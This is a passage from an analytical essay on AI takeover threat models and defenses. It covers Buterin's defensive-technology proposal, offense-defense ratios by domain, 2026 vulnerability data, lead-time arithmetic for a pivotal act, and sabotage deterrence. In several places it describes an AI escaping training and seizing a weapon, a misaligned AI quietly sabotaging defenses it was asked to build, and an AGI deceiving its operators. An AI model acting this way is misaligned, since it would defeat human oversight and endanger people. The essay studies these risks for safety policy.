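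He offered rough figures for airborne disease. Cleaner indoor air might cut transmission by a factor of 4, tests that tell people immediately when to isolate by a factor of 3, and a modest boost to the immune system by a factor of 1.5, for a combined factor of 18. Measles, among the most contagious diseases known, has an R0 of about 15, meaning that one case infects about 15 people in a population without immunity. An outbreak shrinks once each case infects fewer than one other person on average. Dividing 15 by 18 gives roughly 0.8, so even measles would stop spreading.

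A lot depends on the tests, because the diseases in the scenario spread quietly. If the tests miss them, the total reduction is only a factor of 4 × 1.5 = 6, and each case of something as contagious as measles would still infect 2.5 other people. This is why Buterin also wants constant genetic monitoring of the environment, which could detect viruses nobody has seen before.

Buterin thinks a high chance that an attack would at least partly fail might be enough to deter an AI that already has a powerful position to lose, though he does not expect people to win such a war cleanly. This deterrence requires that local authorities run physical security and are not all controlled by the leading AI. It also requires that the AI cannot hack all their defenses at once and does not control public information so completely that nobody wants to build defenses.

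Buterin thought the first condition could go either way, but he was more hopeful about the other two than most people are. He expected that software developers would eventually run excellent bug-finding AI on their code before releasing it, leaving few bugs for attackers to find. He added that if a hundred million superintelligent copies could not write secure code for critical systems, people should doubt that superintelligence is as powerful as the scenario assumes. To counter manipulation, he proposed that people have their own AI, running on their own devices and loyal to them, to analyze what they read. In a short crisis, it might be enough for politicians, civil servants and certain programmers to have one.

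If Buterin is right, the long lead that MIRI wanted is a danger, because defense is unrealistic when one actor gets very far ahead. He would spread capabilities more widely and put more effort into protecting potential victims than into hunting down attackers. He still wants superintelligence to come later, and suggests a treaty on the most advanced hardware.

In *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, Kokotajlo (2025) agreed that people should not treat a single AI hegemon as the only path forward, but he doubted that a second strong and friendly AI would exist. In AI 2027's bad ending, nobody learns how to make an AI loyal to anyone, and the leader could merge with its rivals or drive them out of business. He also thought a six-month lead would probably be too big for defenders to overcome when progress was that fast. He would be more hopeful if several companies stayed within three months of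 the frontier, but he expected the extra work of alignment to set a careful company back by more than that.

Tom Davidson replied in the same discussion that building physical infrastructure takes years, so a delay of six months seemed fine. He saw this as a reason not to merge everything into one AGI project. The two are probably thinking of different attacks, since six months matters little if the attacker has to build an industrial base first but a lot if it needs only a pathogen or a hack.

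Abram Demski raised the problem of sabotage. All the defensive technology in the scenario would come from AI, and the best AIs would be allied with one another, so they could leave out or spoil any defense that would stop them. Davidson suggested that human experts draw up their own list of the fifty most promising defenses and see what the AI missed. Kokotajlo replied that outside experts could likewise list the ten best ways for OpenAI to avoid amassing unaccountable power, and quite plausibly the company would be doing none of them, but people would not agree that this proved bad intent. He expected a misaligned AI to get away with the same thing by spending conspicuously on every defense except the ones that would work.

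Yudkowsky, who had not yet read Buterin's essay, asked why nobody had built an AI to talk people out of AI-induced psychosis before the problem appeared. He added that even after COVID-19, governments did not shut down gain-of-function research, which makes pathogens more dangerous in order to study them. This is a good reply to anyone who expects defenses to arrive automatically, but it is weaker against Buterin, who says that people could build them and should start now. A year later, Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that Kokotajlo's organization, the AI Futures Project, wanted to delay superintelligence until 2040 and spread power across more companies and countries. Both proposals are close to what Buterin asked for.

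### Attack and defense by domain

The balance between offense and defense can be expressed as a ratio of costs. If an attacker has to spend three dollars for every dollar the defender spends, the ratio is 3:1 and defense has the advantage. No single ratio covers the whole world, because it depends on who is attacking whom and for what. A country could also have reason to strike first even when defense has the advantage. It might have to spend three dollars on attack for each dollar its rival spends on defense, but six dollars on defense for each dollar its rival spends on attack. Attacking is then expensive, but less so than waiting to be attacked. The case for a pivotal act has the same form, since it requires only that stopping rivals be easier than surviving what they might build, even if stopping them is hard.

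A 2025 assessment examined one domain at a time whether aligned AI could fend off a takeover. Its authors called their ratings speculative.

| Domain | Balance in 2025 | What AI could add to attack | What AI could add to defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | Strongly favors attack | Rapid creation of new pathogens | Rapid detection, vaccines that spread from person to person |
| Cyber | Moderately favors attack | Automatic discovery and use of software flaws, self-copying | Mathematical proof that code is correct, automatic repair |
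| Persuading populations | Unclear, perhaps favors attack | Propaganda on a huge scale | Fact-checking, tools against manipulation |
| Persuading individuals | Unclear | Arguments fitted to one person's weaknesses | Personal AI advisers |
| Physical attack | Depends on circumstances | Better drones, new weapons of mass destruction | Surveillance, faster response, hardened infrastructure |
| Economic footholds | Uncertain | Gathering resources by legal and illegal business | Occupying the same niches first |

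The last row is close to Christiano's idea of using up free energy. The authors noted one limit, that a law-abiding AI cannot occupy the illegal niches.

The authors also stated a "single domain theorem". If attackers can win in one domain, and winning there is enough for a takeover, defenses in other domains can't prevent it. They imagined an AI that escapes from training, persuades somebody to copy it onto a system connected to a weapon of mass destruction, fires the weapon, and threatens to fire again. The theorem is true almost by definition, so the question is whether winning in any one domain is enough for a takeover. The authors thought an incredibly deadly bioweapon would plausibly be enough.

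The theorem is compatible with the same paper's recommendation of a "Swiss cheese" defense, in which several imperfect layers cover one another's holes. Layers help when an attack has to pass all of them, whereas the theorem applies when an attacker can choose among several routes to a takeover. If an attack has to pass three independent layers that each stop 80 percent of attempts, only 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8 percent, get through. But if any one of six separate domains is enough for a takeover, and defenders have a 95 percent chance of holding each, their chance of holding all six is only 0.95⁶, or about 74 percent. Each additional domain they could lose lowers that chance further. If defenders are certain to hold five domains but have a 60 percent chance in biology, their overall chance is 60 percent, and more work on cybersecurity would not raise it.

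Defenders also have to obey the law. A company could not normally use its defensive AI to shut down someone else's system without the owner's permission, whereas a hostile AI can spend stolen money and copy itself onto any server it breaks into. Defenders might make up for this with public trust, lawfully obtained money and the cooperation of the authorities. The authors concluded that the overall balance was uncertain, and that the world might face an existential threat even after somebody solved alignment.

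### Whether the balance ever changes much

The blogger Maxwell Tabarrok argued in 2023 that people rely too heavily on intuition in forecasts of this kind. The price of computing power has fallen by seven orders of magnitude since the 1970s, so anyone with a phone has more of it than IBM once produced. Hackers have neither disappeared nor taken over, though someone in 1970 might have expected criminals to overrun every computer network. The cost of sequencing a human genome has fallen by six orders of magnitude without a noticeable rise in biological attacks. Tabarrok's main evidence was a graph of war deaths per capita from 1400 to 2013, which fluctuates a lot but has almost no long-run trend. He suggested that attackers are also defenders. An invading country has to hold what it conquers, and hackers need good security of their own, so a technology that makes attack easier may not change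 who has power over whom.

Critics objected first to the graph. Deaths in war depend on how much people will sacrifice before they give up, and on how long a war lasts. The First World War was notorious for favoring defenders, yet it is one of the graph's peaks. The graph's logarithmic scale also makes swings of several orders of magnitude look modest. And historians could not have found a record of the balance shifting far enough to end civilization, because they live in a civilization that survived.

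Encryption is a clear case where the balance between attackers and defenders changed. During the Second World War, it was uncertain whether the codemakers or the codebreakers would win the contest over the Enigma cipher. Today anyone can download encryption that even a major government probably cannot break, though the government may get around it in other ways. This change counts against Tabarrok's claim that the balance is stable, but it favors defenders. It also makes the damage from hacking a poor measure of the balance, because people put valuable things online only once they can mostly protect them.

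The most damaging reply is that even if the balance is stable in the long run, a temporary advantage is enough for a conquest, and a society that has lost everything gains nothing when the balance later swings back. Tabarrok's explanation may also fail for AI, since the history he used is entirely about people fighting people. A country that releases a plague has to fear catching it, but an AI that no longer needed human workers could make the air unbreathable at little risk to itself. Tabarrok is right that anyone who predicts a radical break owes an argument for it, and this asymmetry is a reasonable one.

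### Cybersecurity in 2026

In cybersecurity, attackers and defenders both already use capable AI. In July, *AI Finding Twice as Many Cyber Flaws in 2026* (Claims Journal, 2026) reported that new entries in the public catalog of software flaws were on pace to roughly double the 2025 total. By mid-November, the year's count had passed 100,000 (Abdullahi, 2026, *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*). *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026), also published in July, reported that attackers had exploited only about 1 percent of the flaws that AI discovered. A researcher at the security company VulnCheck said that AI was, for now, helping people who look for flaws more than people who exploit them.

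But if attackers exploit a constant share of all flaws, twice as many flaws means twice as many exploited ones. At 1 percent, for example, the number would rise from 500 in a year with 50,000 new flaws to 1,000 in a year with 100,000. *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month* (Greig, 2026) reports a smaller count that also rose, with Google's researchers finding 127 exploited flaws in all of 2025 and 141 in the first eight months of 2026. The researchers thought attackers might be using AI mainly to study published patches and announcements, and so to exploit flaws that defenders had already found. For example, an autonomous research agent discovered a serious flaw in software from the company BeyondTrust. Within four days of its disclosure, one group of attackers was exploiting it against customers who had not yet installed the fix, and five more groups joined in within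 the week.

The clearest record of this delay comes from Anthropic. In April 2026 the company started Project Glasswing, which lets selected partners use its Mythos model to look for flaws in critical software. Anthropic also searches open-source software itself and keeps a public ledger of the results. By November 2, Anthropic (2026) had counted 37,966 candidate flaws. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 94 percent of those. The company had reported 5,087 flaws to the software's maintainers, including some unreviewed ones, and knew of fixes for 629 of the reported flaws, about one in eight.

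VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted only 217 ledger entries that Anthropic had marked as fixed. Nearly 12,000 new findings had appeared since early September, but only 15 more fixes had. Attackers had exploited just 2 of the 442 cataloged flaws that VulnCheck credits to Anthropic, and its analyst took this as a sign that the danger was exaggerated. But Cornelißen's *Glasswing* (2026) points out that the ledger leaves out flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly repair in their own products. The true number of fixes is therefore higher, though nobody outside those companies knows by how much.

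Almost everyone involved agrees that people are now the bottleneck in reviewing and fixing software flaws. AI models found under 20 percent of the flaws on CyberGym, an academic test, at the start of 2025 and over 85 percent in 2026, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). Human reviewers and maintainers did not speed up to match. Unrepaired flaws also no longer stay secret for long. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cuts the company's wait before publishing serious flaws from 90 days to 30, starting in January 2027, because when one model can find a bug, another is increasingly likely to find it too.

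This supports parts of both cases. Buterin expected developers to have excellent bug-finding AI, and they do. He also expected them to run it before release, but the flaws in the ledger are in software already in use, some of it in products that take months to update. His argument seems stronger for new code, and for old code that developers can simplify. *Claude flagged 493 issues reducing the attack surface of OSS code* (Constantin, 2026) describes using Anthropic's Claude to look for ways to give attackers fewer places to attack in 25 open-source projects. The security researcher Halvar Flake called reducing the attack surface "the one thing that reliably works". This approach also doesn't require anyone to find each flaw before an attacker does.

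### Biology

Large biological attacks are too rare to tally in the same way, so the evidence on biology is mostly expert judgment and rough cost comparisons. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has written that biology favors attack over defense, though he finds it conceivable that future technology could shift the balance toward defense. OpenAI's Rosalind Biodefense program is meant to speed up defensive work, but neither company has shown that defense is ahead.

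One of Tabarrok's critics illustrated the asymmetry by supposing, for the sake of argument, that COVID-19 came from deliberate experiments. Five years in a laboratory that costs $6.8 million a year would come to $34 million, and the critic put the damage from the pandemic at $29.4 trillion. But the attacker's $34 million should be compared with the cost of the filters, lamps and tests that Buterin wants, because the $29.4 trillion is the damage from an attack without those defenses. Buterin did not estimate their cost. They would surely cost far more than $34 million worldwide, although they would work against many diseases at once and prevent ordinary illness too.

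Tabarrok's observation that cheap sequencing has not led to more attacks is only weak reassurance. Another critic noted that sequencing had been affordable for only about eight years, a short time for terrorists with limited resources to take an interest. Reading a genome is also much easier than making a pathogen that spreads. Buterin himself said that his biological defenses do not cover mirror life, organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary life, but he thought mirror life would not give an AI a sudden, clean victory.

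### Attackers smarter than people

The attackers in the 2026 statistics are mostly criminals and governments. They want money or secrets and usually need their victims to keep functioning, so they have no reason to launch an attack that would end civilization. A low rate of exploitation therefore reflects their motives as well as their abilities. Their victims can also recover. A company that loses its data can restore its systems and repair the flaw, and the next company learns from the case. The average result of thousands of these smaller attacks is a poor guide to the first premise of the pivotal act argument, which concerns a single defeat that nobody recovers from.

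Yudkowsky's version of the argument also doesn't assume equal sides, since he expected the first aligned system to be much weaker than the other side. Bensinger's claim is stronger because it applies even when the two sides are equally capable, and the cybersecurity record comes closer to testing it. But defenders in 2026 had a head start that Bensinger's hypothetical defenders would lack, because Anthropic first gave Mythos, a very strong tool, to selected partners who wanted to repair software. Even so, repairs fell far behind the discovery of flaws.

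Demski thought that a superintelligence would probably find a better way to kill people than any plan its critics could think of, and that blocking particular plans therefore proves little. This is plausible but hard to test, because any defense can fail against an attack that nobody can describe. Buterin answers that defenders could use the same intelligence. A strong aligned AI might remove the main bottleneck of 2026 by checking and repairing software faster than any human maintainer. It would still need people's permission to install the repairs, and time to put filters and sensors into millions of buildings. How much time it gets depends on how far the strongest aligned AI is behind the strongest unaligned one, and Kokotajlo and Davidson could not agree on whether even a six-month lag would be too long.

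## The case that no project's lead would last long enough

Kokotajlo worried that defenders six months behind an attacker would be too late. But a careful project that wants to act first may lose a six-month lead before its AGI is safe to use. People who raise this objection can accept all five premises of the pivotal act argument and agree that someone would need a long lead, while doubting that anyone will have one.

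The requirement fits in one line. Let L be the front project's lead, in months, when its AGI first becomes dangerous. Let A be the time it needs to align the system well enough to use, and P the time it needs to carry out the act. The plan can work only if

L ≥ A + P

Suppose alignment takes 12 months and the act takes another 3, so the project needs a 15-month lead. An 18-month lead would be enough, but with a 6-month lead, a rival would reach dangerous AGI when the leader was only halfway through its alignment work.

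Both numbers on the right are guesses. The 12 months match the dangerous year in Yudkowsky's 2017 scenario. P is even harder to estimate because he won't name the act he has in mind. Under his rule of thumb on Arbital, a three-month act requires a lead of nine months if a reckless project would need one more year, and 27 months if it would need four years or longer. In the 15-month example, the one-year lead that Yudkowsky called "improving" is three months too short, while the two-year lead he considered adequate is nine months longer than needed.

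The lead that matters is the one over the first reckless project to reach dangerous AGI, because a careful second project could wait or join the leader. If Yudkowsky is right that the fourth project is typically the one that goes ahead, the leader can ignore a close second and third. But the leader would have to be sure in advance that those two would hold back.

### Gaps between developers in 2025 and 2026

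Nobody can yet measure the lead that matters, which is the lead when the first dangerous AGI exists. The best available substitute is the gap between the systems that developers have already released. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines scores on many tests into the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. The highest score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so a 7-point gap corresponds to roughly six months of progress.

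By this conversion, the leading US companies are very close. In data from late May 2026, Epoch AI put OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro at 159.4, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro at 156.6 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 at 156.2. That puts OpenAI two or three months ahead, though even this lead may be noise, because the scores' uncertainty ranges overlap.

Chinese developers are further behind. For each day since 2023, Epoch AI calculated how long ago the best US model had been no better than that day's best Chinese model, treating scores within one point as equal. In data that runs to December 2025, the gap averaged seven months and ranged from four months to 14. The longest gap was in May 2024, when a Chinese model first surpassed GPT-4. Even a 14-month lead would be one month too short in the example.

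Nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them, so the gap between open and closed models largely overlaps with the one between China and the United States. Epoch AI found that the best open model was on average four months behind the best closed one from January 1 to May 28, 2026, up from three months in an earlier analysis of 2023 to 2025. The method favors open models, because it recalculates the scores many times from random samples of the test results and counts an open model as having caught up if it beats the older closed model in at least 5 percent of them. The gap is six months if the open model must have the higher score outright. The average difference in scores was 8 points, or about seven months at 14 points a year.

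Other measurements are similar. Yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026) describes a tracker, based on a different index, that in June matched the open model GLM-5.2 with a closed model released 3.4 months earlier. The gap seems to be somewhat wider in cybersecurity, where a lagging rival could do a lot of damage. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports a British government institute's estimate of four to seven months, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 estimate of six to seven months.

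| Who is behind whom | Period | Gap in months | Shortfall if the project needs 15 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google and Anthropic behind OpenAI | May 2026 | 2 to 3 | 12 to 13 | Calculated from Epoch AI scores |
| Chinese models behind US models | 2023 to December 2025 | 7 on average | 8 | Epoch AI |
| Open models behind closed models | January to May 2026 | 4 to 7, depending on method | 8 to 11 | Epoch AI |
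| Open models behind closed models in cybersecurity | August 2026 | 4 to 7 | 8 to 11 | Semafor |
| Open models behind closed models in cybersecurity | October 2026 | 6 to 7 | 8 to 9 | Epoch AI |

News reports from the fall of 2026 differ on whether China is catching up. In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (China Daily, 2026) put the performance gap at about 3 percent, the smallest on record. In November, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind, partly because of export controls on chips. Both could be true, since a 3 percent gap might take a week or a year to close, depending on how fast the follower improves. A nine-month lead would still be six months too short in the example, though it would just meet the lowest requirement from Yudkowsky's rule of thumb.

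These figures are rough. As scaling01 points out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, companies release models every few weeks or months, so the measured gap depends on which release one measures from. The real gaps may also be larger than the measured ones. Open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, perhaps because their developers tune them to the public tests, and leading companies hold back some of their best models, as Anthropic did with Mythos. But to meet the 15-month requirement, one of the top US companies would need a hidden lead of about a year over the others, which may have hidden models too.

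### Whether faster research could widen a lead

Measured gaps are poor predictors of future ones if the leader is about to speed up. A project whose AI does much of its research could improve faster and build better AI researchers, which would speed it up further, while its rivals continue at the old pace. The best evidence for something like this comes from METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI systems. Its researchers spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewing about fifteen employees and examining internal data on test scores, training compute, staffing and the use of AI.

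METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The main measure, described in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), was Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, on which scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR would not have been surprised by a true figure as low as 1.3 or as high as 3. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

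*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains why doubling the pace of AI progress implies a much larger speedup in researchers' work. Cotra works at METR but did not work on the assessment or see the redacted evidence. AI systems improve partly because developers use more training compute and partly because researchers find better methods. If only the discovery of better methods speeds up, it has to become perhaps two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Finding better methods also takes both labor and computing power for experiments. In a simple model where the two matter equally, the speed of discovery grows with the square root of labor, so researchers would have to work four to nine times as fast. Cotra's best guess is about ten times, because good ideas get harder to find. If faster AI progress in turn speeds up AI research, a naive extrapolation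 gives superintelligence within a year.

This could help a leader with more chips. In the same model, a rival with equally good AI but a quarter of the computing power for experiments would find improvements only half as fast. Export controls might then matter more as AI takes over research. US companies could pull away from Chinese ones even if both automate research equally well.

The length of the lead depends on how much faster the leader improves than its rivals. Suppose the leader starts three months ahead and spends a year improving at twice the old pace. If its rival stays at the old pace, the leader makes 24 months' worth of progress to the rival's 12, and the lead grows to 15 months, which is exactly enough in the example. If the rival speeds up to 1.5 times the old pace, it ends the year 9 months' worth of progress behind and can catch up in six months. If the rival also doubles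 its pace, the lead falls from three months to six weeks, because the rival can now make the same three months' worth of progress in half the time.

METR could not show which of these cases applies, because it studied only one company and had no comparable access to the internal models or research methods of OpenAI, Google or any Chinese developer. When it included models from all developers, its estimate of the acceleration fell to 1.4. The drop could mean that Anthropic is pulling away. METR also suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to the tests than other companies' models are. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, considers the findings consistent with what both OpenAI and Anthropic had been saying, which would fit an acceleration that the leading companies share.

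A company that sells access to its best model also speeds up its competitors' research, because they can use the model to write code and run experiments. They may also train their own models on its answers, a practice known as distillation. A project could prevent this by keeping its best models to itself, but it would then give up the revenue that pays for its computers. Anthropic at least tries to limit what its rivals learn. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers."

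Faster AI research could also reduce the right side of the inequality, the time the leader needs. If AI halves the time that alignment takes, from 12 months to six, the leader in the example needs nine months instead of 15. It still won't have that long unless its rivals fall far behind. METR's figures don't show that alignment has sped up, because they come from tasks with clear answers, and it is often hard to tell whether a proposed alignment method works. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped this part of the assessment before METR reached a conclusion.

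With a very fast feedback loop, a rival exactly three months behind on the same curve would stay three months behind, but the gap in ability might become huge. The leader's AI might then be able to overpower the rival's, which would make the act quicker and more likely to succeed. The leader would still have only three months for alignment, minus the time the act takes. A fast takeoff therefore makes it easier to have an AI strong enough for the act but leaves little time to make it safe, and Yudkowsky's argument requires the AI to be both strong enough and safe.

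### Sabotage by other states

A rival that can't catch up through research could still shorten the lead by slowing the leader down or stealing its work, which the inequality so far doesn't account for. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that states would sabotage any project that came close to dominating the others. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt once ran Google, and Alexandr Wang headed the data company Scale AI when the paper came out.

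Their reasoning starts with a government watching a rival state rush toward superintelligence. If the rival loses control of its AI, everyone is in danger, and if it keeps control, it may gain what they call a "strategic monopoly" on power, which is close to a decisive strategic advantage. It might find every nuclear submarine and mobile missile launcher, or shoot down whatever missiles survived its attack, so nuclear weapons would no longer deter it. The watching government loses in both cases, so it has a strong reason to act before the project is finished.

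A rival state also has the means to sabotage a project. Its agents could secretly degrade a training run, its hackers could attack the data center, and in the extreme case its armed forces could bomb it. Hendrycks and his colleagues think sabotage is easy enough that every major state can threaten it, so no state dares to make an open bid for dominance. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War, and they think it already describes the leading AI powers' position. To keep it stable, they recommend that states tell one another how they would escalate, build data centers far from cities, and let rivals see enough of what goes on inside them.

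A pivotal act is very close to the bid for dominance that is supposed to provoke sabotage. It doesn't matter much whether the leader's intentions are good, because other governments can't verify them and would lose their independence anyway. If sabotage costs the leader S months, the requirement becomes

L − S ≥ A + P

The 18-month lead in the example had only three months to spare, so a single attack that set the project back by four months would make the lead too short. The saboteur doesn't need an AGI of its own, or even a good AI company. A careful project is especially vulnerable because, during its dangerous year, it has a system worth attacking but can't yet use that system to defend itself.

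The theory's most serious weakness is that states have to know when to act. A nuclear power can retaliate after an enemy has launched its missiles, but sabotage has to come before the project succeeds, since afterward the owner of the superintelligence may be able to stop it. The sign to detect is research that gradually gets faster. METR's researchers worked inside Anthropic with the company's cooperation, but could not rule out an acceleration factor of either 1.3 or 3. According to Mowshowitz, they had expected little acceleration before they started. A foreign intelligence service would usually know less, so it could strike at a harmless project and start a war, or wait too long to stop a dangerous one.

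Hendrycks and colleagues recognize part of this problem. They acknowledge that watching rival projects and agreeing on thresholds for escalation have no neat technical solution. Their remedy is transparency, which a closed project would refuse. The weakness therefore does more damage to their hope for stable deterrence than to their prediction that states will interfere. A leading project that stayed hidden might escape sabotage, but governments that know they could miss the decisive moment have a reason to strike early. MIRI's plan would have to work without anyone knowing whether governments would act too late or too early.

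### A riskier act that may buy little time

In *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, Seth Herd (2024) assumes that developers build AGI that follows their orders. This removes most of the worry about A, but leaves a problem with P. If AI improves fairly slowly, the first AGI won't be able to build tiny machines that melt every GPU in the world. Its operators would have to use more ordinary methods, such as hacking and sabotaging rival projects, then monitoring the world so that nobody starts again. This might fail or escalate into nuclear war, and the operators might lack the nerve to try it.

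But slow progress doesn't remove the reason for the act. Without it, more and more people will control AGIs that can improve themselves. Any of them could order an AGI to hide, build up its strength in secret and attack first, and Herd expects that whoever does so will probably win. Herd compares this to a Prisoner's Dilemma played only once, in which each player does better by betraying the others, although all would be better off if nobody did. Nuclear deterrence has held so far, but with only nine nuclear states. Herd thinks the world could survive for a while with a handful of superintelligences under a few governments, though not indefinitely.

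A commenter saw a contradiction in claiming both that the first attacker wins and that a pivotal act is too hard, because a first attack that stops everyone else is a pivotal act. Herd replied that an act can succeed and still be difficult and bloody. In Herd's view, decent people would hesitate to risk mass destruction, and the eventual conflict would be worse the longer they waited, but someone with fewer scruples might not wait.

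Herd's reply seems right, and it raises a problem for MIRI's plan that a long lead doesn't solve. The plan needs leaders whom others can trust with enormous power, but such people are also likely to hesitate to use it violently. That hesitation uses up the lead, just as alignment work does. After the discussion, Herd concluded that the first groups with AGI would probably attempt a pivotal act anyway, even a risky one. Herd hoped they would declare a worldwide moratorium, share the benefits widely and enforce the ban with as little force as possible.

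Even a successful act might not provide enough time for the work that has to follow it. Sabotage by ordinary means would destroy machines but leave the researchers and much of their knowledge. Enforcement could also get harder every year. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on consumer graphics chips match the performance of the best AI within a year. If that continued, inspectors who began by watching a few large data centers might soon have to watch home computers. The trend would probably slow if the act also stopped research at the frontier, since hobbyists would have less to copy.

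Time pressure could also come from within the project. Suppose a limited AI permanently shuts down every rival project, with the approval of the United Nations Security Council. The people in charge might still feel they had to replace it quickly with a more powerful AI, perhaps because their coalition was falling apart or because they feared losing control of the limited one. They would then have to choose the new AI's goals in a hurry, and they could miss a flaw that would be obvious once someone explained it. The safest answer is to do more of the thinking about goals before the act, but any work left unfinished when AGI arrives adds to the lead the project needs. In the example, six months of such work would raise the required lead from 15 months to 21.

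## The case that governments, not a lab, should stop dangerous projects

Relying on one project's lead is difficult mostly because that project must stop all the others before it loses the lead. Governments can close a data center without winning a race, because they already have courts, police, customs officers and armies. In two essays from 2022, the AI safety researcher Andrew Critch argued that the world needs some way to stop unsafe AGI projects, but that an AI laboratory should not plan to do it alone and by force. MIRI has since come to favor government action too, though it reached that view differently.

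### A conclusion that does not follow

Critch had heard a short version of the pivotal act argument from dozens of people. Its two premises are that AGI could cause human extinction, and that another project will probably build an unsafe AGI if the first group with a safe one lets the others continue. The conclusion is that the first group should use its AGI to destroy the others' hardware, perhaps with drones carrying small electromagnetic pulse (EMP) devices. Critch accepted both premises but not the conclusion. He would reword the second premise to say that the *world* lets the other projects continue, since the group with AGI is not the only one that could stop them.

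A company on its way to AGI will probably develop other startling abilities first. Critch suggested demonstrating these to influential outsiders who had not thought them possible or worrying. For example, a laboratory could let its model break into a copy of a power company's control system while regulators watch. Some of those outsiders would then help bring in rules, so nobody would have to improvise a forcible shutdown at the last minute. Critch did not want to leave regulation entirely to governments, and he expected technology companies to contribute advice and infrastructure.

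Critch is right that the conclusion doesn't follow from those two premises. But it does follow from Yudkowsky's full argument, which also assumes that no ordinary measure would stop every rival in time. They mainly disagree about whether outsiders who have seen the evidence would act quickly and forcefully enough. Critch's approach also requires laboratories to show what their AI can do, which a closed project would be reluctant to do. Even Anthropic, which let METR's researchers in, redacted much of their best evidence.

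### The cost of planning an act

Critch thinks that merely intending a pivotal act does harm, years before anyone has an AGI to do it with. A lab with this intention would have to hire people willing to hack competitors, wreck their hardware, run automated media campaigns against them or threaten them. Other companies would learn of the plan, if only from employees who leave, and would stop cooperating in good faith. They might also fear for their physical safety, since an attack on a data center could go wrong and hurt the people inside. All this would give them a reason to get to AGI first, and hurrying would lead them to take more risks.

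The plan would also damage the laboratory from within. An attitude of "us against the world" is hard to maintain once a team is too large for everyone to know each other, and new employees with conventional opinions would attract suspicion. Critch added in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* that a chief executive would have reason to fear staff who would violate other companies' property for the greater good, because they might also walk out with a thumb drive and use the AGI against their employer. This would make it harder to meet MIRI's 2017 standards, which require employees who can keep secrets and accept the project's chain of command.

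One commenter thought a lab's initial attitude would hardly matter, because once the lab had an aligned AGI, it would ask the AGI what to do, and the AGI would talk it out of a bad act or into a good one. But most of the harm Critch describes comes before there is an AGI to consult. The first aligned AGI that Yudkowsky envisions would also be a poor adviser, because its operators could barely control it.

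Critch's predictions about how people would behave are plausible, but he had no measurements of these effects. He said that DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic did not hold the philosophy he was criticizing, so there was no successful laboratory where the effects could be observed.

Critch thinks humanity should develop ways to disable hardware quickly in emergencies, such as when an AGI has leaked onto the internet or a country is recklessly building one. One example is non-nuclear EMPs, which would do less damage to everything else than explosives would. But he objects to AGI laboratories planning and building these tools, partly because an AGI that recommends an attack might be deceiving its operators. Most people accept that the police may break down a door in an emergency, but they would worry about a company that trained its staff to do it.

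### A pivotal process

Critch's second essay describes how many institutions might together bring about a change large enough to make humanity safe. He calls the change a "pivotal outcome" and the joint effort a "pivotal process". His example is an "AI immune system", in which the whole internet becomes much more secure and a network of EMP emitters shuts down any equipment that seems to be running a rogue AI. This would be a pivotal act if one laboratory imposed it on the world, but a pivotal process if several states and companies designed the emitters and installed them in their own jurisdictions.

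He thinks the process would be safer because it changes the world piece by piece, and easier because nobody sees a single group trying to seize control. He agrees with Yudkowsky that no weak act would be enough, but draws the opposite conclusion. He argues that if every sufficient act is dangerous, no single actor should attempt one.

Yudkowsky replied in the comments that the proposal sounded gentler only because it was vague. He asked who would run the emitters, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what violence they would use against countries that refused. He had chosen the phrase "burn all GPUs" to be frank about how frightening such measures are.

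Other commenters asked whether the immune system could work at all. One, who had spent a career on hardware and software systems, thought engineers could make it fairly hard to hack. Separate machines would inspect internet traffic and could send only alerts in a fixed format to a central computer, and a person would review each alert before the system acted. But an AI would not need to hack the system if the detector failed to recognize it. An imprecise detector would shut down harmless computers or let rogue AIs through, while a precise one would need constant updates to keep up with new AI, and each update would give an attacker another way in. The same commenter wondered what would happen if the system was in the United States and the suspected AI was in China or Russia.

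These are good objections to the example, which Critch offered only as a placeholder for the sake of argument. They also show that a measure isn't mild just because many institutions share the work. Strong prevention requires extensive monitoring and some way to deal with people who refuse to comply, no matter who carries it out.

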